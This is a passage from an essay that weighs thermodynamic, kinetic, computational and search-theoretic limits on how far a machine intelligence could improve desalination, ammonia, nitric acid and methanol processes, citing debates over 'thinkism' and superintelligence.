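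Elimelech and Phillip used this to judge a kind of membrane that nobody had yet made to work. Experimenters had found water running through carbon nanotubes thousands of times faster than standard theory predicts, and some researchers hoped that nanotube membranes would make desalination much cheaper to run. But plants already pumped at only 10 to 20% above the osmotic pressure of the outgoing brine. A membrane with no resistance could remove only that excess, which is at most a sixth of the pumping pressure. Elimelech and Phillip could therefore tell that the membrane would save little energy without knowing how it would be made.

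The same arithmetic can also be used to check records. Menon's *Saudi Arabia sets new world record for lowest desalination energy use* reports that in 2026 the Saudi Water Authority announced 1.55 kWh at a mobile plant in Yanbu. This is slightly below the 1.56 that a perfect single stage needs at 50% recovery, so the plant probably recovers a smaller share of its water or raises the pressure in steps. The report gives neither detail and doesn't make clear whether the figure covers the whole plant. A claim of 0.6 kWh from ordinary seawater would be a mistake or would leave out some of the energy.

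Calculating how energy is wasted can also suggest where to look for a better design. The waste arises because one pressure has to serve water of every saltiness, so an obvious remedy is to shut in a batch of seawater and raise the pressure as it gets saltier. David Warsinger of Purdue University developed this idea in 2015. His group later studied 39 plants, and Purdue University's *Batch design cuts excess energy consumption in reverse osmosis desalination by 82%* reports that the best existing methods could remove 69% of the energy used above the minimum, while future methods such as batch operation could remove 82%. A plant that uses 3.7 kWh would then use about 1.9 kWh with the existing methods or 1.5 kWh with the future ones. These savings are modelled, and the group is still building the larger test site that will compare batch designs with ordinary ones.

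The minimum also limits which freshwater supplies desalination can replace without using more energy. Pumping and treating ordinary fresh water takes an average of 0.29 kWh per cubic metre in the United States, according to the Department of Energy. That is less than half the minimum for seawater even at zero recovery, so no machine intelligence can design a seawater desalination plant that uses less energy than a typical American freshwater supply. In Southern California, however, fresh water takes 2.6 kWh per cubic metre because much of it comes from far away, and the Shuaibah plant already uses less than that.

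### Headroom in other processes

*Generalized Least Energy of Separation for Desalination and Other Chemical Separation Processes* (Mistry and Lienhard, 2013) extends the method beyond salt water. Capturing carbon dioxide is one such separation. Removing the first small amount from a gas takes at least RT ln(1/x) of work per mole, where x is the share of carbon dioxide in the gas. That is roughly 120 kWh per tonne for air, which is about 0.04% carbon dioxide, and roughly 33 kWh per tonne for coal power station exhaust, which is about 12%. Better technology may reduce the energy either kind of capture uses, but it can't change these minimums.

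Chemical reactions also have a minimum energy requirement. Ammonia, the basis of most nitrogen fertiliser, contains nitrogen from the air and hydrogen from water or natural gas. Based on standard tables, making one mole (17 grams) from air and water raises the free energy by about 340 kilojoules (kJ). Industry makes ammonia by the Haber–Bosch process, which passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst. *Mechanistic insights into the non-equilibrium thermodynamics of nitrogen fixation via acoustic cavitation* puts the energy use of that process at 500 to 600 kJ per mole, including the energy in the natural gas that supplies the hydrogen. *Bio-Inspired Photocatalytic Nitrogen Fixation* gives a wider range of 8 to 12 megawatt-hours per ton, or about 490 to 740 kJ per mole.

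Nitric acid, which manufacturers turn into nitrate fertiliser, is different. The same tables give a minimum of only about 10 kJ of work per mole to make the dilute acid from air and water. A century ago, factories made it by passing air through an electric arc, which took 2,400 to 3,100 kJ per mole. Today's plants put a great deal of work into making ammonia, then burn it to get the acid and recover only some of that work, as steam.

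| Process | Theoretical minimum | Current use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing salt from seawater, Shuaibah plant | 1.06 kWh/m³ | 1.7 kWh/m³ | 1.6 |
| Whole seawater plant, US average in 2016 | 1.06 kWh/m³ | 3.7 kWh/m³ | 3.5 |
| Distilling saltier seawater, an efficient recent design | 1.20 kWh/m³ | 4.0 kWh/m³ | 3.3 |
| Ammonia by Haber–Bosch | about 340 kJ/mol | 500–600 kJ/mol | 1.5–1.8 |
| Dilute nitric acid by way of ammonia | about 10 kJ/mol | 500–600 kJ/mol, before credit for steam | about 50–60 |

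The distillation figures come from the Department of Energy, which converts heat into equivalent electricity. They are for seawater with 45 grams of salt per litre and 35% recovery. Boiling seawater and condensing the steam takes about 713 kWh of heat per cubic metre, according to Water Structure and Science. Even if a unit of heat is counted as only a fifth of a unit of electricity, that is equivalent to about 140 kWh. Modern stills need much less because they repeatedly reuse the heat from condensing steam to evaporate more water. Someone who calculated the minimum when simple boiling was the standard method would have seen great room for improvement, and engineers later achieved most of it.

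Physical law prevents any method of making ammonia from saving more than about a third to two-fifths of the energy that a good plant uses now. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence's technology would run close to the physical limits, it could approach this saving but not exceed it. Physical law also leaves room for a far better way of making nitric acid.

The ratio can mislead when the minimum is near zero. Combining hydrogen and carbon monoxide into methanol lowers the free energy, so in principle a methanol plant could deliver work instead of consuming it. All the energy its compressors use is therefore theoretically avoidable, but that doesn't show how hard it would be to avoid. By Luyben's figures, eliminating the energy bill would save only about a tenth of the methanol's value.

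Conservation of matter sets a separate limit on yield. A process that turns 90% of the reacted ethylene into ethylene oxide can get at most 11% more product from the same ethylene, however good the catalyst becomes.

### Why an allowed reaction may not happen

Free energy shows which way a change can go, but not how long it will take, which is the subject of kinetics. Nitrogen and hydrogen could sit in a bottle at room temperature for the lifetime of the universe without making a noticeable amount of ammonia, although the reaction lowers the free energy and gives off heat. The molecules first have to get over an energy barrier. *Diazotrophs for Lowering Nitrogen Pollution Crises* puts this barrier at 420 kJ and the heat released at 45 kJ per mole of ammonia.

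The share of molecular encounters with enough energy to cross a barrier E is roughly e^(−E/RT). For 420 kJ at 25°C, that is about one in 10⁷⁴. Heating the gases to 450°C raises the share to one in 10³⁰, which is still far too small to be practical. A catalyst makes the reaction practical by providing a different sequence of steps with lower barriers. It doesn't change the free energy of the ingredients or the product, so it can't change the minimum work.

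Even with a catalyst, ammonia plants need to run hot to make ammonia fast enough. But because the reaction gives off heat, a higher temperature leaves more of the gas unreacted at equilibrium. Plants compensate by running at 150 to 300 times atmospheric pressure. Thermodynamics allows a catalyst that works quickly at a low temperature, which would let plants use much less pressure.

The need for speed is also why no useful plant can run at exactly its minimum energy use. In desalination, water crosses the membrane only if the pump's pressure exceeds the osmotic pressure, and the energy used to supply the excess is wasted. Elimelech and Phillip give the permeability of a typical membrane as 3.5 × 10⁻¹² cubic metres per second per square metre per pascal. At that permeability, an excess of 10 atmospheres produces about 13 litres an hour per square metre and wastes 0.28 kWh per cubic metre.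 Cutting the excess to 1 atmosphere reduces the waste to 0.028 kWh and the flow to 1.3 litres an hour, so the plant would need ten times as much membrane for the same output.

The same is true of heat, which flows only from hotter to colder, and of chemical reactions, which stop making progress at equilibrium. A better membrane or catalyst gives more output for the same waste, but it can't produce output without any waste.

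How close a plant comes to the minimum therefore depends partly on prices. Biesheuvel and colleagues conclude that cheap membranes lead to higher energy efficiency, because an operator can afford to install more of them and push the water through more gently. Lienhard puts energy at 30 to 40% of the cost of desalinated water. If an American plant could go from 3.7 kWh to the minimum with no extra equipment, its water would become only 21 to 29% cheaper. Reaching the minimum would actually require an infinite amount of membrane, so the cheapest design must use more energy than the minimum.

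Desalination plants use some of their energy on steps other than removing salt. Elimelech and Phillip found that drawing in the seawater, cleaning it, treating the product and discharging the brine together take more than 1 kWh per cubic metre. The theoretical minimum for the cleaning is practically zero, but real seawater contains microbes and dirt that clog membranes. They argued that researchers should look for savings there. A membrane that nothing sticks to would help far more than one that lets water through faster. Researchers cannot infer from the free energy of seawater what such a membrane might be made of, or whether it could also hold back salt and last for years.

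### Ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure

Living things sometimes show that a reaction allowed by physical law also has a workable route. Certain bacteria in soil and in the roots of beans and clover make ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure, using the enzyme nitrogenase (enzymes are proteins that act as catalysts). *Investigating the Molybdenum Nitrogenase Mechanistic Cycle Using Spectroelectrochemistry* contrasts this with the industrial process, which runs at roughly 500°C and 200 atmospheres.

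This is much stronger evidence than a free-energy calculation. It shows that some arrangement of common elements and a little molybdenum can get past nitrogen's high energy barrier without a furnace, and fast enough to be useful to a bacterium. An engineer in 1900 who knew of no catalyst for ammonia could have pointed to a field of clover as proof that one existed. The bacteria also work on a large scale. *Diazotrophs for Lowering Nitrogen Pollution Crises* estimates that they fix about 128 million tonnes of nitrogen a year. *Respiratory energy demands and scope for demand expansion and destruction* puts the output of Haber–Bosch plants at about 120 million tonnes a year and natural fixation on land at half that.

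The energy figures in *Catalyst screening for electrochemical ammonia synthesis*, 244 kJ per mole for nitrogenase and 520 for Haber–Bosch, are not a fair basis for the common claim that the enzyme is more efficient than industry. According to *The Conversion of Carbon Monoxide and Carbon Dioxide by Nitrogenases*, the enzyme uses 16 molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and eight high-energy electrons to turn one molecule of nitrogen into two of ammonia. Eight ATP per molecule of ammonia, at the textbook value of 30.5 kJ per mole, is exactly 244 kJ. The figure therefore appears to leave out the electrons, which do the job that hydrogen does in a factory and which the cell has to get from its food.

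A rough estimate of the energy a cell uses to make ammonia can include both the ATP and the electrons. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2,870 kJ of free energy, and a cell gets about 30 moles of ATP from it, so each mole of ATP takes about 96 kJ of food energy. Making two moles of ammonia takes 16 moles of ATP, or about 1,530 kJ. It also takes eight moles of electrons. A mole of glucose can supply 24, so the electrons use up a third of a mole, or about 960 kJ. The total is about 2,490 kJ, or 1,240 kJ per mole of ammonia. That is at least twice what a Haber–Bosch plant uses and more than three times the theoretical minimum, and it leaves out the energy the cell needs to build the enzyme and keep it working.

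Nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to make ammonia, shows that making ammonia doesn't require great heat or pressure, but it gives no reason to expect a process that uses less energy. Much of the energy the bacteria use goes to speeding up the reaction. The electrons the cell supplies would be enough to make the reaction thermodynamically favorable, and the cell uses ATP to get it over the activation barrier.

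Nitric acid production has by far the most headroom of the processes in the table, but the least evidence that a practical route exists. No known organism turns nitrogen from the air directly into nitrate, so there is no known enzyme to serve as an example.

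## How far calculation can replace experiment

There is no enzyme to copy for making nitric acid, so anyone who wants a better route has to find it by calculation, laboratory experiment, or both. Much of the disagreement over machine invention is about how much of each is needed.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues against "thinkism", his word for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He writes that an intelligence can't produce results without running experiments. He criticizes a scenario in which a superhuman AI learns to design proteins in a few hours, emails orders to some laboratories and has a working nanodevice two days later. He objects that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a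 collider, and nobody can discover how cells age by reading every paper already written. He also objects that experiments take calendar time, because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism.

Kelly expects AI to speed up science a good deal, and in The Technium's *The Thinkism Fallacy* he describes intelligence as necessary but not sufficient. His remark about existing papers is bolder than it looks, because nobody has read all of them and so nobody knows what a reader who had could infer. AlphaFold showed how much a machine can infer from existing data, but biologists had spent decades measuring the protein structures it learned from.

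*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* answers this kind of view with a small formal model in which the best action is a function of only the environment's structure, E, and the goal, G. Practice is not an input. For example, someone who has just read the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening square without having played. The essay accepts that practice is often the most efficient way to learn E.

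A commenter complained that the essay gave no example of a major technology developed without practical experience. The author replied that engineers could in principle build a rocket that worked the first time by doing small experiments on everything relevant, but that this would cost too much. The author thereby concedes a lot, because this approach only replaces experiments on the rocket with experiments on fuels, alloys and hot gas. For a new catalyst, the equivalent small experiments may be most of the work.

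The model also leaves out two difficulties. First, even a reasoner who knows E has to compute the function, and one commenter argued that electrons make this computation so demanding that it is easier to build the device and see what happens. Second, E includes facts beyond the laws of physics, such as the dents in the critics' pinball table or the sulphur in a particular plant's gas.

### Trading tests for thought

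Faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the wait for tests, but on the If Anyone Builds It site, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to speed up the tests too. They cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using improved methods. This is good evidence that clever people can make measurements much faster, but the researchers still had to read the genome from actual DNA, so it is no evidence that people can do without measurements.

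Some who argue that calculation can replace new experiments cite general relativity, which already accounted for Mercury's orbit before the eclipse observations of 1919. They argue that scientists gave the theory little credit for this only because people tend to fit their theories to facts they already know, and that a better reasoner wouldn't need to discount such evidence.

A theory's match with known measurements is stronger evidence when the theory has fewer adjustable numbers. General relativity has none that Einstein could have tuned to fit Mercury's orbit, so the match was strong evidence. A model with fifty adjustable numbers can match fifty old measurements and still be wrong about the next one. Practical methods of calculating chemistry often contain adjustable numbers.

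Yudkowsky and Soares use the GPS satellites as an example of a device that works whichever guess is true. By their account, engineers gave the satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This kind of backup makes more sense for a satellite than for a methanol plant, whose owner sells a cheap product against competitors and can't easily pay for a second reactor in case the theory behind the first is wrong.

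In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a different case against pure thought. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most tasks the practice data don't exist. Plenty has been written about these tasks, but he thinks learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples. He doubts that simulation can fill the gap, because a machine with no access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving. For instance, he thinks AI could help people design drones faster, but doubts that it could design a better drone alone, without advice from the front line or seeing its first prototypes crash.

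Reed's argument about tasks where success depends on what other people want applies poorly to methanol, because buyers want the same molecule whoever designed the plant. Reed's argument about missing records applies better. Journals mostly publish the catalysts that worked, and companies keep their plants' operating histories private. But chemists know the basic laws of their subject, so a machine could in principle calculate its own practice data. The quality of those data would depend on how well it could solve the equations.

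### Counting arrangements of electrons

In most chemistry, electrons obey the Schrödinger equation. Its solution, the wavefunction, gives the probability of every possible arrangement of the electrons, and it is hard to calculate because there are so many arrangements. If a small box of space is divided into 10 × 10 × 10 cells, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each cell. Electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where the others are. Describing two therefore takes 1,000 × 1,000 numbers, and describing twelve takes 10³⁶.

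Chemists use a more economical description. They choose a set of states that a single electron can occupy, and they count the ways of distributing the electrons among those states. Each way is a determinant. With N electrons and M states, the number of determinants is

M! / (N! × (M − N)!)

Full configuration interaction includes every determinant, so its answer is exact for the chosen states. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest such calculation up to then, for a single magnesium atom. Twelve electrons in 100 states give 1.05 × 10¹⁵ determinants, and the calculation took 8.6 hours on 1,500 nodes of a supercomputer. It used 457 terabytes of memory, and would have used 112 petabytes without a new method of compressing the data.

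The same formula gives about 6 × 10³⁰ determinants for two magnesium atoms (24 electrons in 200 states), six million billion times as many. A speck of methanol catalyst with only fifty copper atoms contains 1,450 electrons. In the 35 years before this calculation, the record rose from billions of determinants to trillions, mostly through better hardware, a pace too slow for anyone ever to calculate a catalyst this way.

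### What the approximations cost

Most determinants barely affect the energy. Loos, Damour and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Go Green* for propane, a small molecule with 26 electrons. Another group had already calculated propane's exact energy for a very basic set of states, using 1.3 trillion determinants and running 256 nodes for 113.6 hours. Loos and colleagues began with a few determinants and repeatedly added those that affected the energy most. With 16 million determinants, about one in 80,000, they came within a thousandth of a kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) of the exact answer. This took about six hours on one node, including preparation. Chemists call an error below 1 kcal/mol (about 4.2 kJ/mol) chemical accuracy.

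Coupled-cluster methods start from an approximation in which each electron responds only to the average effect of the others, then add corrections for how electrons avoid each other in pairs, groups of three and so on. The usual standard, CCSD(T), calculates the corrections for pairs and estimates those for groups of three. For propane, it took seconds and was wrong by 0.26 kcal/mol. A version that also includes groups of four was wrong by only 0.0015 kcal/mol but took 42 minutes. The computing time for CCSD(T) grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128.

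Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate method for molecules and solids. It replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, the average number of electrons at each point. Describing the density in the box above takes 1,000 numbers, whether the box holds one electron or a hundred. In principle the density determines the energy exactly, but the exact form of one term in the formula, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown, so chemists have to approximate it. There are hundreds of approximations, and users often rely on benchmark studies or experimental results to choose among them, according to *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A calculation that looks purely theoretical may therefore depend partly on experiment.

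Luise and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, trained a neural network named Skala to supply the missing term. It learned from about 400,000 energy differences, most of which the team had computed with expensive, accurate methods. This is just the kind of self-made practice data that Reed thinks unavailable for most tasks. They tested Skala and several older functionals on a standard set of 76 energy barriers:

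| Method | Cost of doubling the system | Typical error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|
| Full configuration interaction | grows exponentially | none, for the chosen states |
| CCSD(T) | × 128 | 0.26 (total energy of propane) |
| DFT with hybrid functionals | × 16 or more | 1.2–5.1 (barriers) |
| DFT with simpler functionals | × 8 | 4.2–7.8 (barriers) |
| DFT with Skala | × 8 | 1.75 (barriers) |

The propane figure is for one easy molecule, so it makes CCSD(T) look better in this comparison than it should. The barrier tests are also easier than industrial problems, because they cover main-group elements such as carbon, oxygen and chlorine, whereas the catalysts for methanol, ammonia and ethylene oxide contain copper, iron and silver.

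Such metals are harder to calculate because many arrangements of their electrons can have almost the same energy. A famous example is the cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur where the enzyme nitrogenase makes ammonia. A standard model of this cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, each with room for two, which allows more than 10³⁵ arrangements (determinants). Some researchers thought ordinary computers couldn't solve this model and made it a benchmark for quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, solved it on ordinary computers with an estimated error of about 1 kcal/mol, compared with about 63 kcal/mol for an earlier attempt.

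Most of the progress came from better thinking. Zhai and colleagues realised that the cluster has a huge number of competing states, each fairly simple. They ranked the states with hundreds of less demanding calculations, then devoted their computing time to the most promising ones. They also estimated the energy by two methods with different weaknesses, which let them check the answer without an experiment. The computation needed for the exact method does grow exponentially, as sceptics say, but a clever reasoner may not need that method.

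The result is only the energy of the cluster in its resting state, with its atoms held still and many of its electrons left out, which is far from enough to design an ammonia process. Several candidate states are so close in energy that a calculation accurate to 1 kcal/mol can't determine which is lowest. To learn how the cluster breaks up nitrogen, chemists would also need the energies of all the intermediate steps and the barriers between them.

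### What a small error does to a reaction

The speed of a reaction depends on its energy barrier E through the factor e^(−E/RT), so a calculation that gets the barrier wrong by d gets the speed wrong by a factor of e^(d/RT). At 298 K (25°C), RT is 0.592 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted speed by a factor of 5.4.

| Error in the barrier | At 298 K (25°C) | At 523 K (250°C) | At 700 K (427°C) |
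|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kcal/mol | 5.4 times | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |
| 2 kcal/mol | 29 times | 6.9 times | 4.2 times |
| 5 kcal/mol | 4,600 times | 120 times | 36 times |

A factor of 4,600 is the difference between a reaction that takes an hour and one that takes six months. The errors matter less at high temperatures, such as the 250°C of a typical methanol plant, but they would matter more for the low-temperature catalyst that could improve ammonia production.

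Predicting selectivity can require even more accuracy. In a simplified case, ethylene on a silver catalyst at 500 K reacts in only two ways, forming either ethylene oxide or carbon dioxide. A selectivity of 90% means that the first reaction is nine times as fast, which requires its barrier to be lower by RT × ln 9, or 2.2 kcal/mol. A selectivity of 95% requires a difference of 2.9 kcal/mol. Halving the waste therefore depends on a change of about 0.7 kcal/mol, which is smaller than the error chemists allow in a calculation they call accurate.

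If a calculation predicts 90% and the difference between the barriers is wrong by 1 kcal/mol, the true figure could be from 77% to 96%. Errors in two similar barriers often partly cancel. Even if they don't, a catalyst that the calculation puts at 50% is unlikely to reach 95%, because the calculation would have to be wrong by 2.9 kcal/mol. So a machine could use calculations of this quality to rule out most of the bad candidates, but it would need a laboratory to choose among the good ones.

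Chemists' calculations of energy barriers have sometimes been embarrassingly wrong. Theorists had published complete energy profiles of the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction, which joins two small organic molecules through a new carbon–carbon bond. Plata and Singleton (2015), in *A Case Study of the Mechanism of Alcohol-Mediated Morita Baylis–Hillman Reactions*, then studied the mechanism experimentally by observing the intermediate molecules and measuring reaction rates. The calculations matched the experiments so poorly that Winter (2015), in *Making a bad calculation*, called them "not even wrong".

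*Mechanism and reactivity in the Morita–Baylis–Hillman reaction* acknowledges that the earlier calculations failed, but reports that the best current methods agree with the observations within expected errors of 1 to 5 kcal/mol. It adds that reactions like this one, which the solvent strongly affects, are among the hardest to calculate. The new results are a real improvement, but at room temperature an error of 5 kcal/mol leaves the predicted speed of the reaction uncertain by a factor of thousands. The new calculations also came after the experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

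### Chaos and missing measurements

Even with perfect quantum calculations, a designer would still need facts about the particular plant. Suppose each active site on a catalyst meets one gas molecule a second, and one molecule in a million carries sulphur that sticks permanently. The average site then lasts a million seconds, or about twelve days. If only one molecule in a hundred million carries sulphur, the average site lasts about three years. The laws of physics are the same in both cases, so the designer cannot deduce from them how much sulphur the plant's gas contains.

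Somebody with the right instrument could measure the sulphur in an afternoon, but other missing facts are harder to get. The surface of a working catalyst may differ from the surface that went into the reactor, and the pellets may crumble after a year of heating and cooling. A designer who had never seen such a catalyst might not know which of these to worry about.

A related argument is that tiny errors in what people do know can grow until prediction becomes impossible. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates this growth for a ball bouncing among three discs on an ideal table. If the discs have radius R and the gaps between them have length L, an error in the ball's position grows by a factor of at least 2L/R with each bounce. For a radius of 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, that factor is five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 5¹²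 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 centimetres, after twelve bounces. By then nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Neither more intelligence nor better equipment helps much here. Someone who starts with an error of a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and measuring a million times more precisely adds only about nine more. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better.

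Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, apply the idea more widely. After about ten days, for example, weather simulations do worse than a guess from the historical climate. But Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of chaotic motion when they can't predict its details. For a chemical plant, the statistics are usually enough. The gas in a reactor may swirl chaotically, but the engineer needs to know the average rate at which heat reaches the wall, not the path of each swirl. Chaos matters more when one rare event can do the damage, such as a hot spot that sets off a runaway reaction. On the whole, missing facts are a much stronger objection to designing processes by calculation than chaos is.

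### Choosing what can be predicted

Heninger observes that good pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp they know. They don't try to predict twelve bounces. One reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* concluded from this that people would ask a superintelligence for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

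A plant designer can do the same. If the amount of sulphur in the gas is unknown, the designer can add a purifier that removes it. If the temperature is hard to predict, a controller can measure it every second and adjust the coolant. A reactor with twice the necessary volume will still meet its target if the reaction is half as fast as calculated. The designer might also favour reactions of small organic molecules over reactions on metal surfaces, because the behaviour of their electrons is easier to calculate.

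These measures have drawbacks. Purifiers and spare volume add to the cost of a process that is meant to be cheaper. A controller still relies on measurements, though it takes them after the plant is running. A designer who avoids metal surfaces gives up the kind of catalyst that makes the world's methanol, ammonia and ethylene oxide. Nobody knows how many better processes are among the designs that are easy to calculate, and past chemists didn't choose their catalysts for ease of calculation.

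Kelly is therefore right that thought alone won't be enough for a new catalyst in real plant gas, because some of the facts can be learned only from the gas and the catalyst's surface. He is less convincing about how long this must take. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the number of tests isn't fixed, and that a good reasoner can often replace a slow test with a quicker one. Engineers already do this by running catalysts hotter than normal so that they wear out sooner. If the ageing process has an energy barrier of 30 kcal/mol, going from 250°C to 300°C speeds it up about twelvefold, so a month of testing is equivalent to about a year of normal use. But if the true barrier is 25 kcal/mol, the month is equivalent to only about eight months. And if the extra heat causes damage that wouldn't happen at 250°C, the test may reject a good catalyst.

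## Whether a machine can search a space of designs that cannot be listed

Better calculations and quicker tests help only once somebody has a design to test. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no computer program can find a truly new use for an object, although living things do it all the time. If they are right, this would limit what machines can invent in industrial chemistry, because a new catalyst is often a new use for a familiar material. For example, people had worked silver for thousands of years before anyone used it as a catalyst to make ethylene oxide.

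### The engine block and the coconut

The argument is about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to someone pursuing a goal. An engine block drives a car, but it could also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or, with its sharp corners, a tool for cracking coconuts. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
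2. Nobody can deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it cracks coconuts.
3. A program can only work out the consequences of objects, properties and rules that somebody defined in advance, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So a program can't find a use that doesn't follow from those definitions.
5. Truly new uses don't follow from them.
6. So a program can't find truly new uses.

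Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to a box of Lego. The bricks can form a huge number of structures, but the ways they connect are fixed. Once someone adds sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what the parts are.

Steps 1 and 2 are both true, but step 2 matters less than it seems to. A program doesn't need to derive one use of an engine block from another if it can derive both from the block's properties. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. None of those facts is about using engine blocks on coconuts. They reply that this wouldn't be a real discovery, because the answer was already implicit in the premises. But by that standard, every possible catalyst is implicit in the laws of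 physics and the list of chemical elements, so limiting a program to what is implicit there wouldn't rule out any catalyst a manufacturer could use.

Neither a program nor a chemist can use a property that nobody has measured, but either can request an experiment to measure it.

### Endless lists and short programs

The argument's step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no program can find them" is also invalid. A program of a few lines can print every possible text made of letters and spaces, starting with one-character texts, then two-character texts, and so on. It never finishes, but it eventually prints every such text, including the 49-character "Crack the coconut on a corner of the engine block" and any methanol recipe that anyone could spell out in words.

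There are about 10⁷⁰ texts of that length, so the program would take far too long to be useful. It also can't tell a recipe from gibberish. But these objections concern time and judging the results, whereas Roli and colleagues claim that the task is impossible.

Perhaps they mean that no rule separates the real uses from the gibberish. In computer science, for example, no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet a simple procedure finds every program that does stop: run the first program for one second, then the first two for two seconds each, then the first three for three seconds each, and so on. Similarly, someone who can test candidates doesn't need a rule that identifies the ones that work beforehand.

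Roli and colleagues compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal theory of arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. They accept that people can always extend a model to include something it missed, but will never reach one that includes everything. Even if every model misses some use, each use could still be included in some model. A manufacturer looking for a better catalyst doesn't need a complete list.

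Their discussion of robots is more troubling. A robot trying to open a coconut may need to get several things right, and if none of the steps shows any progress until the last, it can succeed only by what they call "blind luck". Suppose a new process needs the right catalyst, additive and solvent, with 100 candidates for each. If the chemist can tell whether each choice is right on its own, 300 tests are enough, but if nothing happens until all three are right, there are a million combinations to try. This difficulty is just as bad for a human chemist, and the remedy for both is some understanding of why the ingredients work.

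### The later defence

Jaeger later developed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He contends that an algorithm's model of the world is its world, so it can't switch to another way of looking at a problem, and that its goals always come from outside. The point about goals doesn't matter here, because the manufacturer supplies the goal, but the point about models has some force. A program that receives only temperatures and pressures can't discover that the yield rose because of rust from a new pipe. But its owners can give it more instruments, or let it order a chemical analysis when its predictions fail.

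Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, add the objection that deciding what is relevant leads to an infinite regress. Before a program can search, someone has to decide which features of the situation matter. If the program decides this by searching a space of possible features, someone has to set the limits of that space too. They conclude that living things must settle what is relevant by some process that no algorithm can fully capture. However, a searcher can end the regress with a rough guess and revise it if the search fails. Neither programs nor people are guaranteed to reach a good enough guess this way.

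In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) answers a similar argument by Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that nobody can model the human nervous system well enough to reproduce its intelligence. He says they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. The distinction between practical and logical impossibility also applies to searching for engine block designs.

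Experiments on tool use haven't settled the question. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) describes a simple program that learned to use one tool for reaching upwards and another for reaching sideways. When a reward required both, it combined them into a tool it had never used. Roli and colleagues could reasonably compare this to building with Lego, since the program only joined existing pieces. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models 14,000 problems that required an unusual use of a household object, such as prying open a sealed box with a key. The models often chose a plausible object, but performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and property of it. They did worst on rare uses. Those models are weaker than today's best, and their low scores don't show that the task is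 impossible for a machine. However, the problems came from a database of 150,000 known uses, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could find a use missing from every list.

### Three methods and eight possible worlds

Mathematics provides a better-founded limit on search. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which shows that all search methods do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems, as long as none tests the same candidate twice.

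An example with three candidate methods, A, B and C, shows why. Each method is either good or bad, so there are eight possible combinations. One searcher tests the methods in the order A, B, C and another in the order C, B, A, and both stop at the first good one.

| A | B | C | Tests needed, A first | Tests needed, C first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | good | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | bad | 1 | 2 |
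| good | bad | good | 1 | 1 |
| good | bad | bad | 1 | 3 |
| bad | good | good | 2 | 1 |
| bad | good | bad | 2 | 2 |
| bad | bad | good | 3 | 1 |
| bad | bad | bad | never | never |

Both searchers succeed on the first test in four worlds, on the second in two and on the third in one. Reacting to results doesn't help, because if A turns out to be bad, four worlds remain, and B and C are each good in two of them.

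Now suppose that A and B are nearly the same recipe, with slightly different amounts of zinc, so that they are either both good or both bad. That leaves only four worlds. Someone with time for two tests will succeed in two of the four by trying A and then B, but in three by trying A and then C. The advantage comes from a fact about chemistry, that recipes as similar as A and B work or fail together.

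The real world is full of such facts. Reaction rates usually change smoothly with temperature, and elements in the same column of the periodic table tend to behave alike. In most of the worlds that the theorem averages over, knowing a catalyst's performance at 250°C would not help predict its performance at 251°C. The theorem doesn't prevent a machine from searching better than people, but any advantage has to come from knowing something about the problem, so intelligence can't work equally well on every problem. Some industrial problems have fewer of these regularities. A trace of one extra element can transform a catalyst, and results from recipes without it may not help predict this.

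### Ten billion combinations

The size of a design space is the number of designs an exhaustive search would have to test, though people often cite it as a measure of how hard the space is to search. A process with ten settings and ten possible values for each has ten billion combinations. At one test an hour, trying them all would take more than a million years.

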